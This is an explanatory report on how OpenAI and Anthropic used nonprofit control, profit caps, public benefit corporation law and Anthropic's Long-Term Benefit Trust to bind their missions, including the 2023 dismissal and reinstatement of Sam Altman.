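# Mission-locked corporate structures as private substitutes for public control of AI

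## What is a mission-locked company, and why did AI founders want one?

A mission-locked company is a business whose legal structure makes it hard for its owners or managers to abandon a stated purpose. The idea is older than AI, but two AI developers have brought it wide public attention. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. From 2019 to 2025 it ran its business through a company that the charity controlled and that could pay investors only a fixed multiple of their money. Since October 2025 it has run the business through a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The charity appoints that corporation's directors. Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in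 the company can elect a majority of its board.

The founders of both companies wrote that advanced AI would affect people far beyond their customers and investors, and that the pursuit of profit alone might serve those people badly. They responded by using private law to write limits on profit-seeking into their companies' structures. How far such limits can do what people usually expect of legislatures and regulators depends on the details, especially who can change or enforce them.

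### Control and money in an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, investors choose who runs it. Each share normally carries a claim on the profits and a vote. Stockholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, who hires the managers. An investor who buys more than half of the shares can therefore replace the board and, through it, the management.

In the post that introduced its trust, Anthropic observed that several mechanisms push directors toward stockholders' financial interests. Stockholders elect and remove directors, and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for a person, body or purpose other than oneself). Nobody else has the right to elect, remove or sue the board. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Lawyers disagree about how far the directors of an ordinary company may favor customers or the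 public over stockholders, but Anthropic set that debate aside.

The pressure to put stockholders first is strongest when someone offers to buy the company. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under the state's Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, and judges generally examine the sale more closely than other decisions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter. Even if its directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, he says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the offer was so far above their advisers' valuation.

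### The parts of a mission lock

A mission lock separates control of a company from the right to its profits. Suppose that investors supply 90% of a company's capital and receive 90% of its profits, but the charter gives the power to elect the board to one special share, which pays no dividend and belongs to a charity. The investors then have no say over who runs the company. Actual structures usually separate the two less completely. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's revised prospectus of November 2026 gives holders of ordinary shares 49.9% of the votes on general matters. A separate company belonging to the founders has a single share with the other 50.1%, and Anthropic's trust has a single share that elects most of the board.

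Lawyers build these locks from a few legal structures. The oldest is the charity, which in the United States is usually a nonprofit corporation. It may earn money and pay salaries, but it has no stockholders and may not distribute profits to owners. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable purpose. If a charity controls a business, the executives of that business answer to a board that has no owners to make money for.

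A purpose trust can fill the same role. In most trusts, trustees hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees of a purpose trust instead pursue a purpose and have no such beneficiaries. The three lawyers helped design Anthropic's trust as the company's outside counsel, so their post is reliable about the intentions behind the trust but less so about its strength.

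A charity or trust needs votes to control a company, and a special share class can supply them. The company's charter creates these shares with their own voting rights, which can be large even if their claim on profits is tiny. A profit cap instead limits what investors can receive. It gives nobody control, but it leaves the people in charge with less to gain by putting profit first. Under OpenAI's cap, the first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

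### What a Delaware public benefit corporation must do

The remaining part, the public benefit corporation (PBC), changes the directors' own duties. Delaware first authorized the form in 2013, and nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs now trade on public markets or plan to, according to Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*. They include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade.

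Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The statute sets no weights or order of priority. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, the director has no personal conflict of interest in it, and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. This protection, called a safe harbor, would probably cover both a board that took careful advice and then favored stockholders every time and a board that gave up a great deal of profit for safety.

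Other provisions widen this discretion. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, so someone the company harms cannot use the balancing rule against the board. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the company's certificate provides otherwise. This matters because Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

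The reporting duty is light. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, the relevant facts and an assessment of success. The company need not publish the statement or seek outside certification unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require it. Only stockholders can sue over how the board balances competing interests, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares.

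Judges have rarely had to interpret these rules. The most important decision came on July 29, 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, ruled in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their studies, had approved a conversion of debt into shares that raised two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders, whose stakes shrank, sued, arguing that the committee of disinterested directors behind the deal should have pursued alternatives worth more to stockholders. The court held that the Revlon duty does not bind the directors of a PBC and that the safe harbor protected the committee, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). The judge suggested that an adapted form of closer review might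 still apply to such sales, but dismissed the case without defining it, as Reed Smith's *Decision of first impression* points out.

So directors of a PBC may accept less money for stockholders in a sale. The case doesn't show that a court would require them to, since the plaintiffs wanted a better price and did not complain that the directors had neglected a mission.

The PBC form lets directors weigh the public interest, but it does not by itself lock in a company's mission. Anthropic likewise concluded that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone other than stockholders or give them a reason to use this latitude. Stockholders still elect the board. The PBC subchapter also sets no special voting threshold for giving up PBC status, so the ordinary procedure for amending a certificate of incorporation applies, in which the board proposes a change and stockholders approve it.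 Investors with enough votes could elect directors who share their view of how to weigh the public interest, and later drop the public benefit. Founders who want to prevent this have to give some of the votes to someone other than those investors.

### Why the founders wanted a lock

OpenAI's founders believed that nobody could stop the development of AI. Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, said so in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first, and that a nonprofit could make the technology belong to the world while its staff earned startup-like rewards. In another email that year, he proposed a five-person governing group that included himself and Musk, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email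 from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

By November the plan was more specific. In correspondence that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, which would elect two outsiders by majority vote. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released a technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Musk answered that an ordinary for-profit corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. The safety rule was strong, but only the founders and the outsiders they elected would enforce it.

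In December 2015, OpenAI publicly announced itself as a nonprofit that would "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). It argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. The press release, as copied that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), also called for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's current page has only "as possible".

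In 2018 OpenAI set out these aims in the OpenAI Charter, which is a published statement of principles, not a corporate charter filed with a state. In it, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI also declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

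The Charter's most unusual commitment was that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. An ordinary board could not easily make such a promise, because keeping it might wipe out the stockholders' investment. When it first took in investors, OpenAI (2019) wrote that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if those investors received nothing. But the Charter named nobody outside OpenAI to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or close to AGI, so that judgment was left to the people the promise was meant to restrain.

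It is unclear whether the promise still holds. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles for OpenAI that did not include it. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's willingness to step aside. In his post, Altman committed to being transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention this change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

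Anthropic's argument is more economic and starts from externalities, the effects, good or bad, that a transaction has on people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public cannot. The larger the external effects, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect the public. It believes that AI may create larger external effects than any earlier technology, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity, as well as enormous benefits to health and safety.

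Anthropic wrote that profit and the public good support each other in most daily decisions, and it expected its trust to stay out of those decisions. The trust was for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether managers have reason to test a future model carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. OpenAI's founders in 2015 had wanted to be free of any need for financial return. Anthropic wanted financial returns, with a safeguard for the rare occasions when profit conflicts with the public good. This difference owes a good deal to what had happened at OpenAI in between.

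### Why they also wanted investors

OpenAI's donors announced $1 billion in commitments in 2015, but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit by Musk (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI says its founders had calculated by early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of computing power a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise. It says talks with Musk about a for-profit company broke down because he wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, while the others believed no individual should have absolute control of OpenAI. This is one party's account in a legal dispute, but OpenAI also quoted a December 2018 email in which Musk wrote that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

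OpenAI created a capped-profit company in 2019 to raise capital while still serving its mission. It wrote that it needed billions for computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal structure struck the right balance between the two goals. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. Fortune's *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised* (2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion that the charity United Way says it raises each year. The forecast has held up for the industry as a whole. According to figures compiled in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), Anthropic alone had raised over $30 billion by September 2025, and it made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

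The founders also argued that their safety mission required investment. Anthropic held that effective safety research requires access to the most advanced models, which are expensive to build, and that a company can set an example to its rivals only while it remains commercially viable. In Morley and colleagues' blunter account, the founders believed that Anthropic must also lead in technology and sales to lead on safety. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to grow. Because it makes commercial success a condition of the mission, directors can cite the mission to justify almost any profitable decision.

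Both companies tried to address the danger by warning investors in advance. In 2019 OpenAI had every investor and employee sign an agreement that its obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole financial stake. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later explained the profit cap in similar terms, saying that it removes the incentive "to capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic's filing for its public offering describes the founders as "stewards of our mission" and warns that the company's structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests and lower the share price.

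### What they said about governments

None of these documents presents a company's structure as a reason for governments not to intervene. In his first email to Musk, Altman wrote that the project would obviously comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. The Charter promises to cooperate with other research and policy institutions but gives governments no part in OpenAI's decisions. In its later essay on planning for AGI, OpenAI hoped for a global conversation about how to govern these systems and how to share their benefits and access to them. By April 2026 Altman was writing that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI laboratories. He also wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and international agencies before going further.

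Anthropic gave law a more definite role in its reasoning. It wrote that it had invested in its own governance because technology was moving so fast that the laws and social norms that restrain other high-risk industries had yet to catch up with AI. On this account, the trust fills a gap in public control. Anthropic does not say in its post what should happen to the trust once the gap closes, or discuss whether having a respected trust might make it easier for a company to argue that closing the gap is not urgent.

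### Four questions about any structure

The founders were sincere enough about their missions to give up some freedom. How much freedom a structure takes away depends on who chooses the people in control, who can remove them, who can change the rules, and who can enforce the rules. The table gives the usual answers in the United States, though details vary by state and statute.

| Question | Ordinary company | Charity | Public agency |
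|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the controllers? | Stockholders, usually with one vote per share | Usually the sitting directors, who pick their own successors | Elected officials, often a president or governor with a legislature's consent |
| Who can remove them? | Stockholders | Fellow directors, or a court in a suit by the state attorney general | The elected executive, within any limits in law, or the legislature by impeachment |
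| Who can change the rules? | The board and the stockholders together | The board, although the law ties existing assets to the charitable purpose | The legislature |
| Who can enforce the rules? | Stockholders, by suing directors | Mainly the state attorney general | Courts, in suits by people whom a decision injures, and legislative committees |

The answers have to be read together. Trustees whom nobody can remove have little power if stockholders can rewrite the trust, and a strict duty has little force if nobody who can sue wants to enforce it. In an ordinary company every answer leads back to the stockholders, and in a public agency every answer leads, less directly, to voters or the courts. A charity's directors largely answer to one another, with the attorney general as the main outside check. The AI companies' locks are most like the charity's arrangement. Morley and colleagues themselves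 compare how Anthropic's trustees choose their successors to how a nonprofit hospital's board does.

Critics claim that these structures give private trustees, whom the public can neither choose nor remove, control that should be democratic. They also claim that the structures fail to restrain the pursuit of profit. Marquis (2025), in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, calls PBC status a form of "ethics-washing" that helps AI firms avoid broader oversight. Lévesque concludes that the leading companies, whatever their legal form, put financial interest first when conflicts arise.

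## How did OpenAI's nonprofit control and profit cap work before 2024?

From 2019 to 2023, the directors of the OpenAI nonprofit held almost all the legal power over OpenAI. They chose new directors, could remove one another, and controlled the business through a company that the nonprofit owned outright. On November 17, 2023, they used this power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

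### The chain of control

Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* explains that the 2015 charity, OpenAI, Inc., was a Delaware nonstock corporation, a company without shareholders. When its board decided in 2019 to raise money from investors, it created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership, in which limited partners put in money and share the profits while a general partner runs the business. Investors and employees became the limited partners. The general partner was OpenAI GP LLC, a separate company wholly owned by the nonprofit.

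OpenAI later lengthened the chain to accommodate Microsoft, its largest investor. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) traces the chain as it stood when Altman was dismissed.

| Entity | Role | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Inc. | The charity | Its own board |
| OpenAI GP LLC | The link between the charity and the business | The charity, as sole owner |
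| OpenAI LP | The partnership of investors and employees | OpenAI GP, as general partner |
| OpenAI Global LLC | The later operating company, in which Microsoft held 49% | OpenAI GP, as manager |

The nonprofit's control came from OpenAI GP's right to manage the other companies and did not depend on the size of the nonprofit's stake. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that this stake was 50% or less. Control also helped protect the nonprofit's tax exemption. In a 2003 case about a Texas hospital group, a federal appeals court said it would presume that a charity's partnership with a business served charitable purposes as long as the charity kept control.

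Two rules limited conflicts of interest on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on any payout to investors or employees. The 2019 board had eight members, three of them employees. As OpenAI described them, the rules covered directors' stakes in the partnership but not their ties to its investors. Reid Hoffman, an outside director, already sat on Microsoft's board when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an unsigned digest of court filings.

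The nonprofit also transferred assets to the new company. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the nonprofit received in return a capped stake equal to the assets' market value, which an independent appraiser had estimated. It also received a residual stake, the right to whatever remained after everyone else had reached their caps.

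Most of the staff moved to the company as well. OpenAI said in 2019 that the nonprofit would still run educational programs and policy initiatives. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before that March, and of no grants or research it had produced, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Nadella may not have known everything about the nonprofit. Still, a board with few or no staff of its own has to rely for information on the company executives it is supposed to supervise.

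### What investors and Microsoft agreed to

The agreement that put the mission ahead of investors' returns opened with a warning, in large purple boxes, that the partnership might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so. The general partner could put all of the cash flow back into research without owing the investors anything. A later version for OpenAI Global advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI arrived.

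Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring plans, stresses that OpenAI created this duty by contract, in the company's operating agreement. The contract was stricter than public benefit corporation law, which requires directors only to balance the mission against other interests. But because the duty existed only in the contract, it would end if the contract ended.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It never held a voting seat on the nonprofit's board, although Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Fortune (2019) that it was entitled to one and had not yet taken it. According to Ithildin's digest, Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and the right to sell products based on OpenAI's technology.

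Microsoft's licenses would end when the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had achieved AGI, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Until then, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for the computers it needed to improve that technology.

### How the profit cap worked

OpenAI capped each investor's total return at a multiple of the amount invested. For first-round investors, the multiple was 100, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch used when OpenAI announced the structure. Any return above the cap went to the nonprofit.

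| Investor's share of profits without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from that share |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Below the $1 billion cap, the investor would keep every extra dollar, as in an ordinary company. To reach the cap in ten years, the investment would have to grow by about 58% every year. So the cap mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, an outcome its founders thought AGI might bring.

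Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, questioned the profit cap before her company first invested in OpenAI. In a July 2019 email quoted by Gizmodo, she wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", apparently comparing it with their market values. She was not sure that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

The order of payments also put the nonprofit's residual stake last. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, early investors and employees were paid first, up to their caps. Microsoft then took most of the profits until it had recovered its $13 billion, and a smaller share until it reached its own cap. The technology writer M.G. Siegler puts these shares at 75% and 49%. Both sources are secondary accounts of private contracts, so they support only a rough calculation. Ignoring the payments to early investors and employees,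 Microsoft would have recovered its money once OpenAI had paid out about $17 billion in profits. It would have reached a cap of $92 billion, the figure in its own planning documents, only after about $179 billion. For comparison, Sacra estimates that OpenAI's total revenue in 2023 was about $1 billion.

### Did OpenAI loosen the caps?

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to cap later investors' returns at lower multiples of their investment, and it did. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post collecting public statements, reports that OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor and that Altman described it in 2021 as "single digits now". Ithildin's digest gives Microsoft's terms.

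| Year | Microsoft's investment | Cap on its return | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |

The digest is unofficial, but its three caps add up to $92 billion, which matches the target Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported from those documents.

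OpenAI did loosen the cap in another way. Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the change at the time. Evidence in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft largely confirmed the reports in May 2026. Musk's lawyer showed Nadella a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board with a footnote about the 20% increase, and Nadella confirmed the memo's figures.

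It is less clear how much of the cap would rise. Ithildin's digest applies the increase only to the $60 billion for the 2023 investment, which would become about $124 billion after four increases and bring Microsoft's total to $156 billion. GeekWire's report implies that the whole $92 billion would roughly double. In either case, the cap was no longer a fixed amount. A fixed cap gives the nonprofit all profits beyond that amount, however long it takes to reach. If the cap grows by 20% a year, investors who wait longer may receive more, and the threshold for the nonprofit's share may rise as fast as the company grows.

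Employees' returns were capped too. Ithildin's digest puts the cap at $150 billion for the company that held their stakes, and at "north of $250 billion" for all investors and employees combined. If that is right, the nonprofit would have received little beyond its own capped stake until OpenAI had paid out $250 billion.

By the time of the trial, such sums seemed plausible. NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit* reported an estimate of $135 billion for Microsoft's stake. The 2025 recapitalization had removed the caps, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts, so this figure is the value of ordinary shares and can't be compared directly with a limit on payouts. But it suggests that the caps were removed at about the time they might have begun to reduce investors' returns.

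### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman had considered ending the nonprofit's control well before the board fired him. According to Ithildin's digest, he shared a plan with Microsoft in February 2022 to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". The evidence from Musk's lawsuit needs to be read with some care because his lawyers chose exhibits that helped his case, as GeekWire warned about one large batch.

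In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chair Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. Their public statement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its ability to do its job (Fortune, 2023).

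The directors said little more at the time. Toner wrote on November 29 that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not been trying to slow OpenAI's work. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Altman had set executives against one another. The resulting document was 52 pages long, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

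Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had discussed Altman's behavior with Sutskever for a long time before the vote. In a deposition for the trial, she said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She answered no when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

The board named Murati interim chief executive, but she soon moved to rehire Altman. Brockman resigned in protest. By the morning after the dismissal, Microsoft had set up a subsidiary that could employ Altman, Brockman and any staff who followed them, and would buy out those employees' stakes in OpenAI. An OpenAI co-founder estimated the cost at about $25 billion. About 95% of the employees then threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, according to a Wired report that Aprill and colleagues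 cite.

The remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about it. He publicly regretted his part in the dismissal and voted to bring Altman back because he feared OpenAI would collapse.

On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, chaired the new board. The other members were Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept his seat. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board, a position it gave up in July 2024. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, when OpenAI also added three outside directors.

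Microsoft influenced these choices without having a vote. Nadella testified that he objected to two candidates with ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation, who became one of the three new directors. He said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

### What the outside review found

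Taylor and Summers, the two new board members, oversaw an outside review of the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of witnesses and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report.

According to the summary, Altman's conduct did not oblige the old board to dismiss him, but the board acted within its "broad discretion" and accurately described its reasons in its public statement. WilmerHale attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had hurried, without giving notice to key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or offering Altman a chance to respond, and that they had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith,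 according to OODA Loop (2024).

The summary is the best public account of the board's legal position, but two directors who owed their seats to the settlement supervised the review, and outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report. Murati's testimony also makes trust and safety look harder to separate. If a chief executive misleads colleagues about a safety review, a board that cares about safety has a reason to stop trusting him, even if it has no complaint about any product. It is unclear whether the board knew in November 2023 about that incident.

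### Legal power and practical leverage

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. No investor could veto the dismissal or vote them out, and no court overruled them. But they lacked the practical leverage to make others accept the decision, and Altman's supporters had a lot of leverage. If the employees had moved to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing power, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI, but OpenAI would have had almost no staff. Musk's lawyers later quoted Nadella's 2023 boast: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

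Money probably strengthened the employees' resolve. OpenAI was reportedly arranging a sale of existing shares that would value it at $80 billion to $90 billion, and Aprill and colleagues suggest that the employees' letter would have meant more if its signers had not stood to gain from selling shares. OpenAI told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for calling the letter a cash grab. It described the employees as dedicated and mission-driven, and saw no reason to doubt that their support for Altman and Brockman was genuine. The same employees could have had both motives.

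The profit cap was supposed to weaken the profit motive, but it did little here. At that valuation, the whole company was worth less than the employees' cap alone, which was $150 billion according to Ithildin's digest. Employees therefore stood to gain from each increase in OpenAI's value much as they would have at any other startup.

### Did the lock fail, or did the board misuse it?

One explanation of these events is that the lock could never have held, because staff could leave and capital and computing power could be withdrawn. Aprill and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that the structure was carefully designed to protect the charity's purposes, but that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge. Ordinary boards can also lose a fight with a popular chief executive, but a mission-locked board is more exposed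 because it exists to make decisions that may cost investors and employees money, and it needs their cooperation to carry those decisions out.

The other explanation is that the board had enough power and used it badly. Nadella testified that he repeatedly asked directors what Altman had done and got no meaningful answer, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. He called their handling "amateur city". He had an interest in that account, since it plays down Microsoft's part. He also denied demanding Altman's return, while McCauley recalled that he "wanted to restore things to as they had been". But WilmerHale's findings support much of his criticism. The directors had Sutskever's long document but gave the public one vague phrase. Even Murati, who shared some of their concerns, did not stand by the decision.

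The directors had a plausible reason for some of the secrecy, because advance notice would have alerted the people best able to stop them, and Microsoft needed only a night to prepare to hire OpenAI's staff. That reason does not explain why they failed to give a fuller account once the dismissal was public.

The two explanations lead to different expectations about other companies. If the main problem was leverage, a trust or a foundation with special voting shares is open to the same threat, however well its trustees behave. The trustees' control should be weakest where employees hold valuable stock and one investor also supplies the computing power. It should be stronger where the company has several suppliers of computing power, and where many staff would side with the trustees in a dispute. After one defeat, trustees may also avoid fights they expect to lose, so a long period without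 conflict would not prove that the company was keeping to its mission.

If the main problem was the board's conduct, the same legal power should work better if held by trustees who have their own staff, investigate properly, give detailed reasons and have a successor ready. Narrow decisions, such as delaying one product for stated safety reasons, should also be easier to defend than suddenly removing a popular leader.

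OpenAI's directors faced strong opponents and also made serious mistakes, so this case alone cannot separate the effects of the two. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on their side, but Microsoft could still have hired those who wanted to leave. Designers of other mission locks therefore have more reason to plan for opponents' leverage, which good conduct by trustees can reduce but not remove. Two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, later argued that AI companies need outside regulation.

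## Who controls Anthropic under its Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Two groups share control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of people with no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders have held 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters since Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. Public investors cannot outvote either group, but it is less clear whether the founders, with some help, could override the Trust.

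### The 2023 design

Anthropic planned early for an outside check on its directors. The documents for its first major funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Meanwhile, Anthropic had lawyers search the plan for weaknesses, and at the close of its third major round it replaced the committee with the Trust.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law with five voting trustees and an administrative trustee. The administrative trustee is a Delaware trust institution that, as Morley and colleagues explain, does little beyond keeping the arrangement under that state's courts and law. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The voting trustees must use their powers so that the company balances this benefit with the other interests that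 directors of every public benefit corporation already have to weigh. The Trust therefore changes who picks Anthropic's directors without holding the company to a stricter standard.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, became chair. The others were Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety.

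Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Before doing so, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't have to follow them. Morley and colleagues describe the short terms as a form of accountability, because trustees often reevaluate one another. The drawback is that a trustee who quarrels with the company needs colleagues' support within a year to keep the seat. The public has no part in that decision.

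The Trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which originally let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones, and the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic said it was phasing in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure, and because it thought a company works best with few people to consult when it is young but needs more checks as it matures and affects society more. When it created the stock, Anthropic also gave a board seat to investors in its then-current and later funding rounds.

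Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. This notice does not let the trustees veto an action, so to oppose one they have to act through the directors they elect.

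Some press accounts overstate the Trust's power. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains more exactly that the Trust can elect and remove directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. By the same reasoning, a trustee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has to persuade directors or replace them.

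Trustees also need to know what is happening inside the company. Anthropic agreed to give them any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, but it may withhold some, for example to protect confidential customer information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This puts the trustees in a better position than OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023, which had little or no staff of its own. But they still depend on the company for most of what they know about it, and they must already know enough to request the information they need.

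### How quickly the Trust filled its seats

The trustees gained their majority in April 2026, more than a year before the four-year limit. As the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston recounts, Anthropic announced on April 14 that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that Trust-appointed directors now made up most of the board. By then the board had grown to seven seats, four of which the Trust could fill. The Trust's other appointees were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and technology executive Jay Kreps.

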